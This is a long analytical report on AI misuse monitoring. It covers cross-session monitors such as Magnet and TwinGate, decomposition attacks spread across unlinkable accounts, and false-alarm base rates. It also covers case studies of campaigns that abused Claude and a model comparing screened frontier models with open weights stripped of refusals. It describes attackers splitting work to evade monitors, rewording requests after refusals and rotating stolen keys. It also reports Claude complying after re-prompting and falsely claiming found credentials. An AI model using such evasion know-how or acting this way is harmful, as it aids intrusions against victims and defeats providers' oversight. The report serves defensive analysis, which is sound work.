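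Magnet, the monitor that Isak and Dressman propose, instead uses a checklist, written by experts, of the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, a language model marks which components the assistant's answers have supplied, and the marks stay on the user's record. The monitor flags the user once the record includes a set share of the components for any one kind of attack. It ignores the stated purpose of a request, because a misuser can easily invent one.

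Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. Their published rates are consistent with a split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios, and the false alarm counts in the last column are based on that split.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 3 of 168 |
| Judges the user's 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 7 of 168 |
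| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 6 of 168 |

Most of the improvement comes from looking across sessions at all. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the detector that kept 20 messages, too few to show that a checklist is better. Magnet held up better when the attacker flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, its catch rate fell from 73% to 66%, while the other detector's fell from 59% to 43%, although both rates fluctuated between tests.

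Magnet's checklist never removes a mark, so a user can't offset suspicious requests with ordinary work, as they could with a running total. Honest users keep their marks too, so a web developer who builds login pages and writes email software for years may collect marks for many components of a phishing kit. The harmless scenarios in the test came from public ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks, so they probably included few such users. Magnet can also find only attacks that experts have already broken down into components, and the test assumed one user with one account.

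The order of the steps may provide further evidence. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a monitor that assigns each tool call to one of six stages of an attack, from looking around to taking data out. The stage can't be observed directly, so the monitor uses a hidden Markov model to infer it from 20 features of the call and the previous call's probable stage. It then applies five rules to detect suspicious sequences within a window of ten calls, such as reading sensitive data and sending it elsewhere soon afterwards.

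ChainWatch is a design that nobody has tested on real traffic, so its detection and false positive rates are unknown. Narayan and colleagues trace it by hand through five known attacks. In one, an agent checks a bank balance, lists the payees, adds a new one and transfers money, and the monitor would raise a critical alarm at the transfer. A customer paying a new supplier would make the same four calls. ChainWatch is meant mainly to protect users from malicious tools, and it runs on the customer's side, where someone misusing the agent could leave it out. A provider could apply the same idea to the tool calls in its own traffic.

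### When the provider can't link the accounts

According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), standard monitors can catch essentially all attacks within one context while wrongly flagging one harmless session in twenty, but they do poorly when an attack is spread over many accounts. The paper's proposed monitor groups each new request with similar earlier ones from all users, and a second model judges whether the group forms an attack.

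*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no account data. It trains a small model to place requests that serve the same harmful aim close together, even if their wording has little in common, and blocks a request that lands close enough to an earlier one. To protect honest users who repeat themselves, another model detects near-copies of earlier requests and gives them the same verdict as before. On a dataset of 3.62 million requests, TwinGate blocked at least one part of about 77% of the harmful tasks, and fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. At an error rate of 0.2%, an honest run of 1,000 requests would still have an 86% chance of at least one block if the errors were independent.

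Later in 2026, Sun, Zhao and colleagues reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They built 91 harmful programming tasks that together need 365 pieces of code, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. A monitor was allowed to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten monitors they tested reliably stopped attacks while staying within both limits. An adapted TwinGate blocked nothing when set to respect the limits.

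On the main test, the best monitor within the limits judged each request together with a running summary of previous requests, an approach adapted from earlier work on lightweight sequential monitors. It still let 97.6% of attacks through. On a separate set of unfamiliar tasks, it let through 2.5% of attacks but also blocked 65% of the lookalikes.

Better reading of the requests wouldn't solve this, because an attacker's request for a piece of code can be identical to an honest one. To stop a task, the monitor has to block at least one of its pieces, and it then also blocks honest users who want that piece. If the attacker makes one attempt and nothing about the accounts gives the attack away, the lowest possible attack success rate is

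1 − B/D

where *B* is the number of lookalikes the monitor blocks. *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every task, choosing the piece with the fewest lookalikes each time. For these 91 tasks, *D* is 1,998, or 17.5% of all the lookalikes. The 1% limit allows about 114 blocks, so even an ideal monitor would stop only about 6% of attacks.

If honest users keep recognisable accounts and attacks come from new ones, an ideal monitor that is stricter with new accounts could stop every first attempt while blocking only 0.8% of the lookalikes. But this advantage shrinks when the attacker can retry. Under a 1% limit, attacks succeed 37% of the time with two attempts per piece and 92% with sixteen.

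Sun and colleagues also calculated how a monitor would perform if it could identify which answers end up with the same person. It would stop every attack and block no lookalikes. The other monitors therefore need a way to connect accounts, such as payment details or verified identities. Making new accounts expensive would also help by limiting retries.

These results may be too pessimistic for a long intrusion. Each task had only two to six pieces, whereas an agent working through hundreds of steps has to carry results from one account to the next, which may leave traces linking the accounts. The researchers also chose the number of lookalikes, and fewer would make the monitor's job easier. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for decomposition by agents, still calls good defences an open research question.

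### The cost to honest work

Honest agents pass through the same screens. Cunningham and colleagues found that 0.05% of exchanges were flagged. If those flags were all independent mistakes, an honest run would have about a 5% chance of being wrongly stopped at least once in 100 exchanges, 39% in 1,000, and over 99% in 10,000. To stop no more than 1% of honest 1,000-exchange runs, the provider would need an error rate of about one exchange in 100,000.

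Wrong flags are probably not independent. A document that triggered the classifier at step 40 is usually still in the agent's record at step 41, and some customers do work that resembles misuse throughout. Suppose all the wrong flags fall on the 2% of runs that involve security work, where they affect 2.5% of exchanges. The average across all runs is still 0.05%, but only about 2% of 1,000-exchange runs would get a wrong flag. Each of those would get about 25 if it continued, which would make the service nearly useless to people who defend networks.

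A provider can respond by requiring more suspicion to trigger a block, but then more misuse gets through. It can use a fallback, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, so that a wrongly flagged customer loses some capability instead of the whole run. Or it can verify security professionals and give them a less restricted service, which works best when the wrong flags are concentrated among certain customers. In the example, verifying the customers behind 2% of runs would remove all the wrong flags without weakening the screen for anyone else. But the provider then depends on its vetting, and verified accounts become more attractive to steal.

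### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if misuse is rare enough. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, belong to misusers. Magnet's test results imply that it catches 75% of attacks and wrongly flags 6 of every 168 harmless users, or about 3.6%. At those rates, it would flag 75 misusers and about 35,700 harmless users. Only about one flag in 480 would be correct, compared with more than 95% of flags in the test, where half of the scenarios were attacks. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take about 6,000 hours.

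The same problem affects the sequential test. A total of 9.2 means the evidence multiplies the odds of misuse by 10,000. If the odds started at about 1 to 10,000, they are now about even, so about half of the accounts that cross the threshold would be honest. To be 99% sure before a ban, the provider would need a threshold of about 13.8, which takes 276 steps on average instead of 184 and so gives the misuser about 90 more steps.

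A provider can use both thresholds, the lower one to start a closer review and the higher one to ban the account. It can also assume higher starting odds of misuse when it has other evidence, such as that the account is new or was paid for with a stolen card.

### Privacy, stored data and other providers

Linking accounts means collecting and comparing information such as payment details, devices and network addresses. Sun and colleagues note that stronger identity checks reduce users' access and privacy. This may most hurt people with honest reasons to stay anonymous.

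A monitor also can't use records that the provider has deleted. A slow campaign could run longer than Anthropic's 30-day minimum retention period, and the records of its early steps could be gone before it ends. A provider might keep a running total or a checklist after deleting the text, since either takes up far less space than a full record and reveals less about the customer. But a reviewer would then have nothing to check an alarm against, and if most alarms are false, honest customers need that check to protect them from a ban.

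A misuser can also divide the work among several companies, so that each can examine only its own share of the steps. Isak and Dressman used a single model family for each attack, but they expect attacks would succeed more often if each part went to the model least likely to recognise it. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, a weak model that the attacker could run locally split up the questions and combined the answers, so no provider had to receive the request that stated the harmful aim. Companies could pool their warnings, but matching customers across services would require sharing the identifying information that privacy rules are meant to protect.

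## How long have real campaigns run before the provider stopped them?

The survival figures so far come from calculations and from attacks staged by researchers. Public information about real campaigns comes mostly from the providers, which choose which cases to publish and what details to include. They describe targets and stolen data at length and give a duration for some operations, but they rarely give the number of requests or refusals.

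### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

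The group's software split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main transitions, such as from scanning a network to exploiting a flaw in it. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second.

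In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database, and a person needed five to twenty minutes. An intrusion involving both jobs would take the model three to ten hours.

Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", but some intrusions had already succeeded by then. The detection could have come from a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many steps, or from a much simpler alarm for requests sent faster than a human could type. Anthropic doesn't specify which signal led to it.

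After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It doesn't say whether the accounts it hadn't yet banned kept attacking, but ten days would be enough for 24 ten-hour intrusions in a row. There are signs that the group passed its access to some networks to other teams, which banning Claude accounts can't undo.

The number of targets that weren't breached can't measure how well Claude's safeguards worked either. Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or claimed to have found secret information that was actually public, so the operators had to check its results. Some intrusions probably failed because of such errors, and others because the target had good defences.

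Anthropic didn't publish a start date for the GTG-1002 campaign or a count of refusals, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long it ran, in days or in requests.

### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from hacking to weapons design, and Anthropic chose them as its most notable cases, not as typical misuse.

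The most elaborate hacking campaign in the collection is GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a group associated with Russian intelligence. Its agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until the products no longer flagged it. Every new detection by a defender starts another round of this work, so the group needed lasting access to a capable model. Anthropic doesn't state in its written account how long the rebuilding continued.

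Anthropic suspects that GTG-50014, a criminal group, belongs to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment. During one break-in, the group stole a victim's API key for Claude, then used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. One affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, attackers used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

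The table lists GTG-1002 and five hacking groups from the 2026 collection.

| Group | Known length | Scale | What ended it | Already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, espionage | Ten days of bans after detection; earlier period unknown | About 30 targets | Bans | A handful of intrusions |
| GTG-20006, espionage | Not stated | More than 20 targets | Anthropic reports disruption without details | Theft of mail from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records |
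| GTG-50014, extortion | Three weeks on one stolen key; 34 hours for one token theft | Many victims, including about 200 customers of one software company | Bans | Theft of over a terabyte from one victim |
| GTG-10007, espionage and exploit research | At least a month for one line of work | About 50 targets | Bans | Break-ins at an education company and a retailer; over a dozen possible new flaws |
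| GTG-50020, extortion | Four days for one series of attacks | About 30 AI companies in that series | Anthropic reports disruption without details | Theft of about 26 gigabytes from an earlier victim |
| GTG-50029, political hacking | A month on stolen keys | 42 targets | Anthropic reports disruption without details | Access to at least 14 targets |

A survival time would have to measure the time from a group's first harmful request to its ban, and none of these lengths does that. The 34 hours are how long one theft took, and it might have lasted much longer if there had been more to steal.

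The three weeks on a stolen key are hard to interpret for another reason. The key belonged to a paying customer, so the attackers' requests were mixed with that customer's ordinary traffic. Anthropic lists this cover as one reason criminals want such keys. A provider that notices the misuse can't treat the account holder as the culprit, and the customer may revoke the key before the provider notices anything. Anthropic doesn't explain how the use of this key ended. GTG-50029, which Anthropic describes as one French-speaking person, rotated stolen keys for the same purpose, so its month of activity may have consisted of many short runs on different keys.

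Still, the campaign lengths help show how quickly a provider would need to respond. If an attacker takes over a company's cloud systems in three hours, even a one-day classifier repair comes too late.

### What refusals and bans did to the campaigns

The only refusal rate in Anthropic's collection concerns GTG-30006, an Iranian actor who built surveillance malware through free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work into fragments across later, smaller sessions. If each attempt had an independent nine-in-ten chance of refusal, the actor could have got each answer after ten attempts on average, but splitting the work was probably easier.

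In several other cases, operators changed their requests after a refusal and kept going. Claude declined to produce a weekly report for a Chinese domestic security operation, but after further prompting it produced guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for control. The operator of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia negotiated milder wording after refusals and kept building the same system. A weapons cell in Yemen had many of its requests blocked but still got far enough with its rocket guidance software to conduct a test launch, which appears to have failed.

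Operators did not get around every refusal. A Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. The campaign continued, but without its most dangerous request, and recording only whether the campaign survived would miss that difference.

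Bans often delayed campaigns only briefly. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through subscriptions under new identities. In the earlier model of repeated bans, if each account lasts a month and takes three days to replace, bans lengthen the campaign by only about 10%.

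Operators with spare accounts can resume almost immediately after a ban. Anthropic found that people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning for training Alibaba's models. When Anthropic banned that pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. A fake-news operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

A ban may come too late even if the user never regains access. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's access to Claude but didn't affect the system, which runs on local models.

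Safeguards sometimes led people to use a weaker model. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu viruses and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Because the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. This was one of the longer runs in the collection, but the safeguards limited what the researcher got from it.

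Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, made a similar switch. It tried to copy Fable 5's cyber capabilities by collecting the model's answers, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show what most misuse looks like. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up the threat the actor posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage.

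The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The increase coincided with more work inside networks that attackers had already entered. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. If Anthropic's ability to recognise intrusions improved more than its ability to recognise simple malware requests, the share would rise even if attackers behaved as before.

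About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, so most of these actors had an agent available. But 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Long intrusions by agents were therefore probably a small minority of the misuse Anthropic found. An average time to a ban across all 832 accounts would mostly reflect people building tools, so it might be of little use for estimating how long a campaign like GTG-1002 can run.

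The study reports no such average or refusal counts. Its sample would tend to overstate how long accounts last before a ban, because Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough recorded activity to match to the catalogue. An account that Anthropic banned after three requests would rarely qualify. The median account used 16 different techniques, which suggests that many had been active for some time.

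GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100, while several low-risk actors used more techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to how its software linked the steps into an operation that mostly ran by itself. A monitor that counts suspicious techniques would therefore have had trouble identifying the most dangerous group in the study.

Other companies see different parts of the same campaigns. Microsoft investigated GTG-20006's hotel Wi-Fi attacks from the victims' side. It concluded that AI had helped with a significant part of the group's operations, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine*. Evidence from victims' devices can date an intrusion, but it can't show how often a model refused to help with it. OpenAI warned Anthropic about an operator who kept returning to its platform, and the tip led Anthropic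 to a political influence campaign in Kenya. Google has published a tracker of attempts to copy its models, which is a different problem from intrusion.

Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic analyses several campaigns in more depth than OpenAI does in similar reports but gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. Without the number of attempts, even a complete list of long campaigns couldn't show how unusual they are.

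### What would 3,000 requests without a stop prove?

The thousands of requests in the GTG-1002 case allow a rough estimate of the chance that an agent is stopped on any one request. If an agent sends 3,000 requests in a row without being stopped, that chance is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At 0.1% per request, a streak that long would have a probability of 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and a higher chance of being stopped would make it even less likely. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after *n* trials without an event is roughly 3/n.

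The published cases don't justify that figure, partly because none of them documents such a streak. Anthropic's "thousands of requests" refers to the peak of a campaign that had several accounts and many instances of Claude working in parallel. Claude may have refused some requests, and the software could then have tried again.

A campaign can also reach a large total by spreading its requests across many accounts. The Chinese AI company Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 56 requests per account. A campaign of that size could continue without a pause even if the provider banned every account before it reached 100 requests.

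At three requests per second, an agent sends 3,000 requests in about 17 minutes. A provider that reviews stored traffic every few hours would have no chance to act in that time, so an uninterrupted streak would be evidence about refusals and real-time blocks but not about later detection.

The calculation also assumes that every request carries the same risk. If only 30 of the 3,000 were exposed steps, the same streak would show only that each exposed step had less than about a 9.5% chance of being stopped. A safeguard within that limit could still be effective, since one that stops one exposed step in eleven would end about 94% of runs with 30 such steps.

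One of Anthropic's fraud cases shows how misleading an average over requests can be. A Chinese company ran dating apps on which Claude posed as thousands of different people and produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed that the company was deceiving its customers. If none of those messages had been stopped, the rule of three would put the chance of a stop below one in 780,000 per message. That estimate would apply to flirtatious messages and would not help predict how often a safeguard stops an exploit.

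Threat reports also pick campaigns partly because they got far, which can make the chance of being stopped look too low. Suppose 1,000 groups each start a campaign, and every request has a 0.2% chance of ending it for good. Two or three of the campaigns would get through 3,000 requests. If the provider published only those, a reader applying the rule of three would conclude that the stop chance was below 0.1% per request, half its true value. The rule's confidence level assumes that someone picked the run before knowing how long it would last.

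### Weak safeguards, or older models?

Some evidence from long campaigns suggests that safeguards on individual steps are weak. One person with stolen keys worked for a month and got into at least 14 organisations. Anthropic acknowledges that in one of the Chinese surveillance cases, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. A strong check on each step should have interrupted such work repeatedly, even if the operator could always start again.

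But many of the steps in these campaigns were ordinary programming, translation or data processing, which the safeguards were right to allow when checking each one separately. In the two toxin-research cases, Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to let most such work through. A long run on permitted steps shows that the provider needs a better view of the whole campaign, not that the check fails on the steps it is meant to stop.

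All the hacking cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic found none on Fable or Mythos. By June 2026, it had put real-time cyber blocks on its most capable models. Fable 5 resisted Anthropic's automated attacker far better than Opus 4.7 did. The 2026 campaigns are therefore weak evidence of how long an intrusion would last behind Fable's classifiers.

The absence of Fable cases does not prove that those classifiers work. Fable 5 launched in June and was then suspended, so customers could use it for only about 65 days up to the end of August, a little under a quarter of the nine months that Anthropic's collection covers. Suppose its safeguards made no difference, hacking campaigns were spread evenly over those months, and half of the groups active while Fable was available chose it. Each campaign would then have had about a 12% chance of involving Fable. Anthropic's section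 on hacking describes six groups, and the chance that none of them used Fable would be about 47%.

We can infer even less about screening from the absence of Mythos models, because only vetted partners had access to them. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model and failed every time. Those failures are evidence about access controls, which can stop an attacker from sending even a first request.

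Missing cases distort both interpretations. Campaigns that Anthropic never detected may have lasted longest, so leaving them out makes the safeguards look stronger than they are and could hide successful intrusions on Fable. People who gave up after a few refusals also rarely appear in these reports, which makes the safeguards look weaker. Reports do sometimes mention early stops. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), for example, lists the "auto-disruption" of a North Korean malware campaign. But a provider may not recognise an abandoned attempt as the start of a campaign, and would have little to report if it did.

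Zhipu's switch away from Fable is therefore unusually valuable evidence, because it shows both an attempt that the safeguards discouraged and the reason for the switch. It is still a single case, and Zhipu wanted to copy the model's skills, which takes many usable answers, whereas someone breaking into a network may need only a few. Anthropic's investigators also need time to find a campaign, so an intrusion that started on Fable in late August could easily have been too recent for the September report.

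## What does an automated campaign gain from weights that never refuse?

The campaigns in Anthropic's reports all ran through a company that could refuse a request, block a response or ban an account. Someone who runs a model on their own hardware avoids the classifiers and account monitoring, which run on the provider's systems. The model still has the refusals that training built into its weights, but researchers have shown that a person with the weights can remove those refusals. "Refusal-free weights" here means a model that no longer refuses requests and runs without a provider screening the traffic.

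AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out that a developer who publishes weights can no longer repair safeguards, choose who gets access, or withdraw the model. This makes a downloaded model more dependable for a long campaign, because nobody can suspend a copy on someone else's machine. By contrast, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, every run on it had to stop or move to another model.

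Several recent open-weight models had little refusal to remove. In AISI's cyber tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally, and a few repeat attempts got past these refusals. When AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, its safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive operations, according to the news site The Decoder. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but their result fits what the two government institutes found with Kimi K3.

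### Why the gain grows with the length of the task

A run can fail because the agent makes an error it can't recover from, or because a safeguard stops it. If the two risks are independent and each stays constant, the chance of getting through a task of length *t* is the chance of avoiding a fatal error multiplied by the chance of avoiding a stop:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T(error)) × 2^(−t/T(stop))

Here T(error) is the half-life the run would have if only errors could end it, and T(stop) the half-life if only safeguards could. Multiplying the two terms adds their exponents, so the run has a combined half-life *T* given by

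1/T = 1/T(error) + 1/T(stop)

The combined half-life is always shorter than either of the two. If one is much shorter than the other, it largely determines the combined half-life, and lengthening the other hardly helps.

Suppose a frontier model has an error half-life of 12 hours, measured in the time a skilled person would need for the work. Used through an API, it also has a stop half-life of 3 hours, as it would if each step had a 1% chance of ending the run and the agent took about 23 steps to do an hour of human work. Its combined half-life is then 2.4 hours. A weaker model with refusal-free weights and an error half-life of 5 hours would keep the full 5 hours, because it has no stops. A thief who stole the frontier model's weights and removed its refusals would get the full 12 hours.

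| Length of task | Frontier model through an API | Weaker refusal-free model | Stolen frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 97.6% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| 1 hour | 75% | 87% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 24 hours | 0.1% | 4% | 25% |

The choice of model hardly matters on a five-minute task. The weaker model succeeds over three times as often as the screened one on an eight-hour task and about 37 times as often on a 24-hour task, though it usually fails at that length too.

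All these half-lives are invented, and the stop half-life is the least certain, because no provider has published one. The ranking depends on it. If T(frontier) and T(weak) are the two models' error half-lives, the screened frontier model does better whenever its stop half-life is longer than

T(frontier) × T(weak) / (T(frontier) − T(weak))

In the example, this is 60/7, or about 8.6 hours. With a stop half-life of 30 hours, the screened model would finish 52% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 33% for the weaker one. A misuser with a lasting universal jailbreak could have a stop half-life that long, and would then have little reason to switch to a weaker model.

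A jailbreak can also make errors more likely, as it did in Anthropic's tests on science questions. If a jailbreak halved the frontier model's error half-life to 6 hours, the model would finish only 40% of eight-hour tasks even if no safeguard ever stopped it, and it would lose most of its lead over the weaker model.

### What interruptions cost

A stop often only pauses the run until someone deals with the problem, rather than ending it as the formula assumes. Each pause takes some of that person's time. At a stop rate of 1% per step, a run of 1,000 steps is interrupted about ten times, and a campaign that attacks 30 targets in parallel, with one such run per target, is interrupted about 300 times.

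If each interruption took two to ten minutes, as a human review did in one GTG-1002 example, 300 interruptions would take 10 to 50 hours. An agent that takes ten seconds per step would run for about 17 minutes between interruptions, so with 30 agents running at once, one would need help about every 33 seconds.

If each interruption takes five minutes, one person can keep at most about four such agents working. At a stop rate of 0.1%, the same person could keep about 34 working. A reduction in the stop rate that looks minor in a test of single requests could let one operator run about eight times as many agents.

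Software can handle some interruptions without a person. It can resend a request that the model refuses only some of the time, and a fallback to another model needs no response. Even a ban may not need a person if the operator has spare accounts. A person is more likely to be needed when the model refuses the same essential step every time, or when a new account requires an identity check. If software handled nine in ten interruptions, only about 30 of the 300 would need a person, and weights that never refuse would save the operator much less time.

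Removing refusals doesn't remove the agent's own errors either. In the earlier example, 1,000 steps correspond to about 43 hours of human work. If a person fixes every problem and restarts the run from the same point, the average numbers are:

| Setup | Stops per run | Serious errors per run | Problems in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model through an API | 10 | 2.5 | about 375 |
| Weaker refusal-free model | 0 | 6 | about 180 |
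| Stolen frontier weights | 0 | 2.5 | about 75 |

Switching to the weaker model halves the number of problems but more than doubles the number of errors. Errors may take longer to deal with than refusals, because software can recognise a refusal immediately, while a false result may go unnoticed for many steps.

### The same weights with and without safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, and comparing them comes closest to showing what a frontier model can do with and without cyber classifiers. Anthropic tested cyber skills mainly on Mythos.

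ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Each flaw has up to 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.44 milestones in a single uninterrupted attempt and achieved full code execution on more than half of the flaws. When the testing software prompted the model to continue each time it stopped early, the average rose only to 10.75, so a lack of persistence explained little of the failures.

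In OSS-Fuzz, another of Anthropic's tests, the model has to find a flaw without being told where to look. The test covers about 830 entry points in 228 fully patched open-source projects. A model gets some credit for a crash that corrupts memory, more for a "write primitive", which lets an attacker change the program's memory, and full marks for taking control of the program. Mythos 5 got full marks on 13 targets.

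The table compares Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when Fable's classifiers flag a request. Both ran without safeguards.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average milestones out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| OSS-Fuzz: crash or better | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz: write primitive or better | 32.4% | 18.2% |

Anthropic also ran cyber tests on Fable 5 with the fallback turned off, so that the classifiers blocked flagged requests, and reports that Fable made no progress. With the fallback on, Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8, so Anthropic didn't publish separate cyber scores for it. An attacker who doesn't try to hide the purpose of the work therefore loses about half of ExploitBench's milestones with the fallback and practically everything without it.

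Nobody in these tests tried to get past the classifiers, so the gap for a skilled, determined misuser is probably smaller than the measured gap. It is probably still large, because the separate jailbreak tests produced few successes on whole tasks.

Mythos 5 still refuses most openly malicious requests by itself, so a thief with its weights would have to remove those refusals. The gap between Fable and Mythos may also have narrowed since June, because Fable 5.1's safeguards allow some searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic still designed them to block the same risky dual-use work as Fable 5's safeguards.

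### How far behind are the weights that anyone can download?

Few misusers could steal a frontier model's weights. Most would have to use the best open-weight model, so the benefit of avoiding safeguards depends on how far behind the frontier that model is.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April, scored 151.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days later.

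The estimates for cybersecurity are mostly longer.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate cyber tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability index | 6–7 months for GLM-5.3 |

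The last estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its own figures the gap is closing.

In AISI's main network test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh of 32 stages, where it stalled. The test simulates an attack on a company with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached the seventh stage with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. AISI can't tell whether it stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The simulated network has no active defenders, so the test measures the agent's own errors but not the risk that a victim would notice the attack.

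A constant error rate doesn't describe a campaign that stalls at one hard stage. Someone misusing weights that never refuse can restart as often as the hardware allows, but retrying doesn't help if every attempt fails at the same stage.

Other tests also suggest that open-weight models compare better with closed models on short tasks. The Israeli security company A Security planted 14 vulnerabilities in each of several test websites and had different models investigate the same leads. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities in every run, more than any of the closed models. This is one vendor's test with three runs per model, and it didn't include Anthropic's models.

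Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested longer attacks on simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a WIRED report, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives overall and a restricted OpenAI model completed about 81%. In the harder scenario, where the agent had to break into one company to reach another, DeepSeek's model completed 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's completed 27.

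Longer tasks therefore increase both the advantage of having no safeguards and the disadvantage of using a weaker model. Suppose the error half-life of frontier models is now 12 hours and doubles every four months. An open-weight model that trails by four months has an error half-life of 6 hours, and one that trails by seven months has about 3.6 hours. By the formula, the screened frontier model is the better choice only if its stop half-life exceeds 12 hours in the first case, or about 5 hours in the second. As the lag shrinks, even fairly weak safeguards on a frontier model make an open-weight model more useful to a misuser. Strengthening those safeguards further would then do less to prevent misuse.

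Open-weight models can be only months behind closed models and still be much less capable at any given time. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models and also weaker than Opus 4.8, Fable's fallback, though Opus 4.8 had safeguards of its own. AISI warned in July that its result couldn't show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

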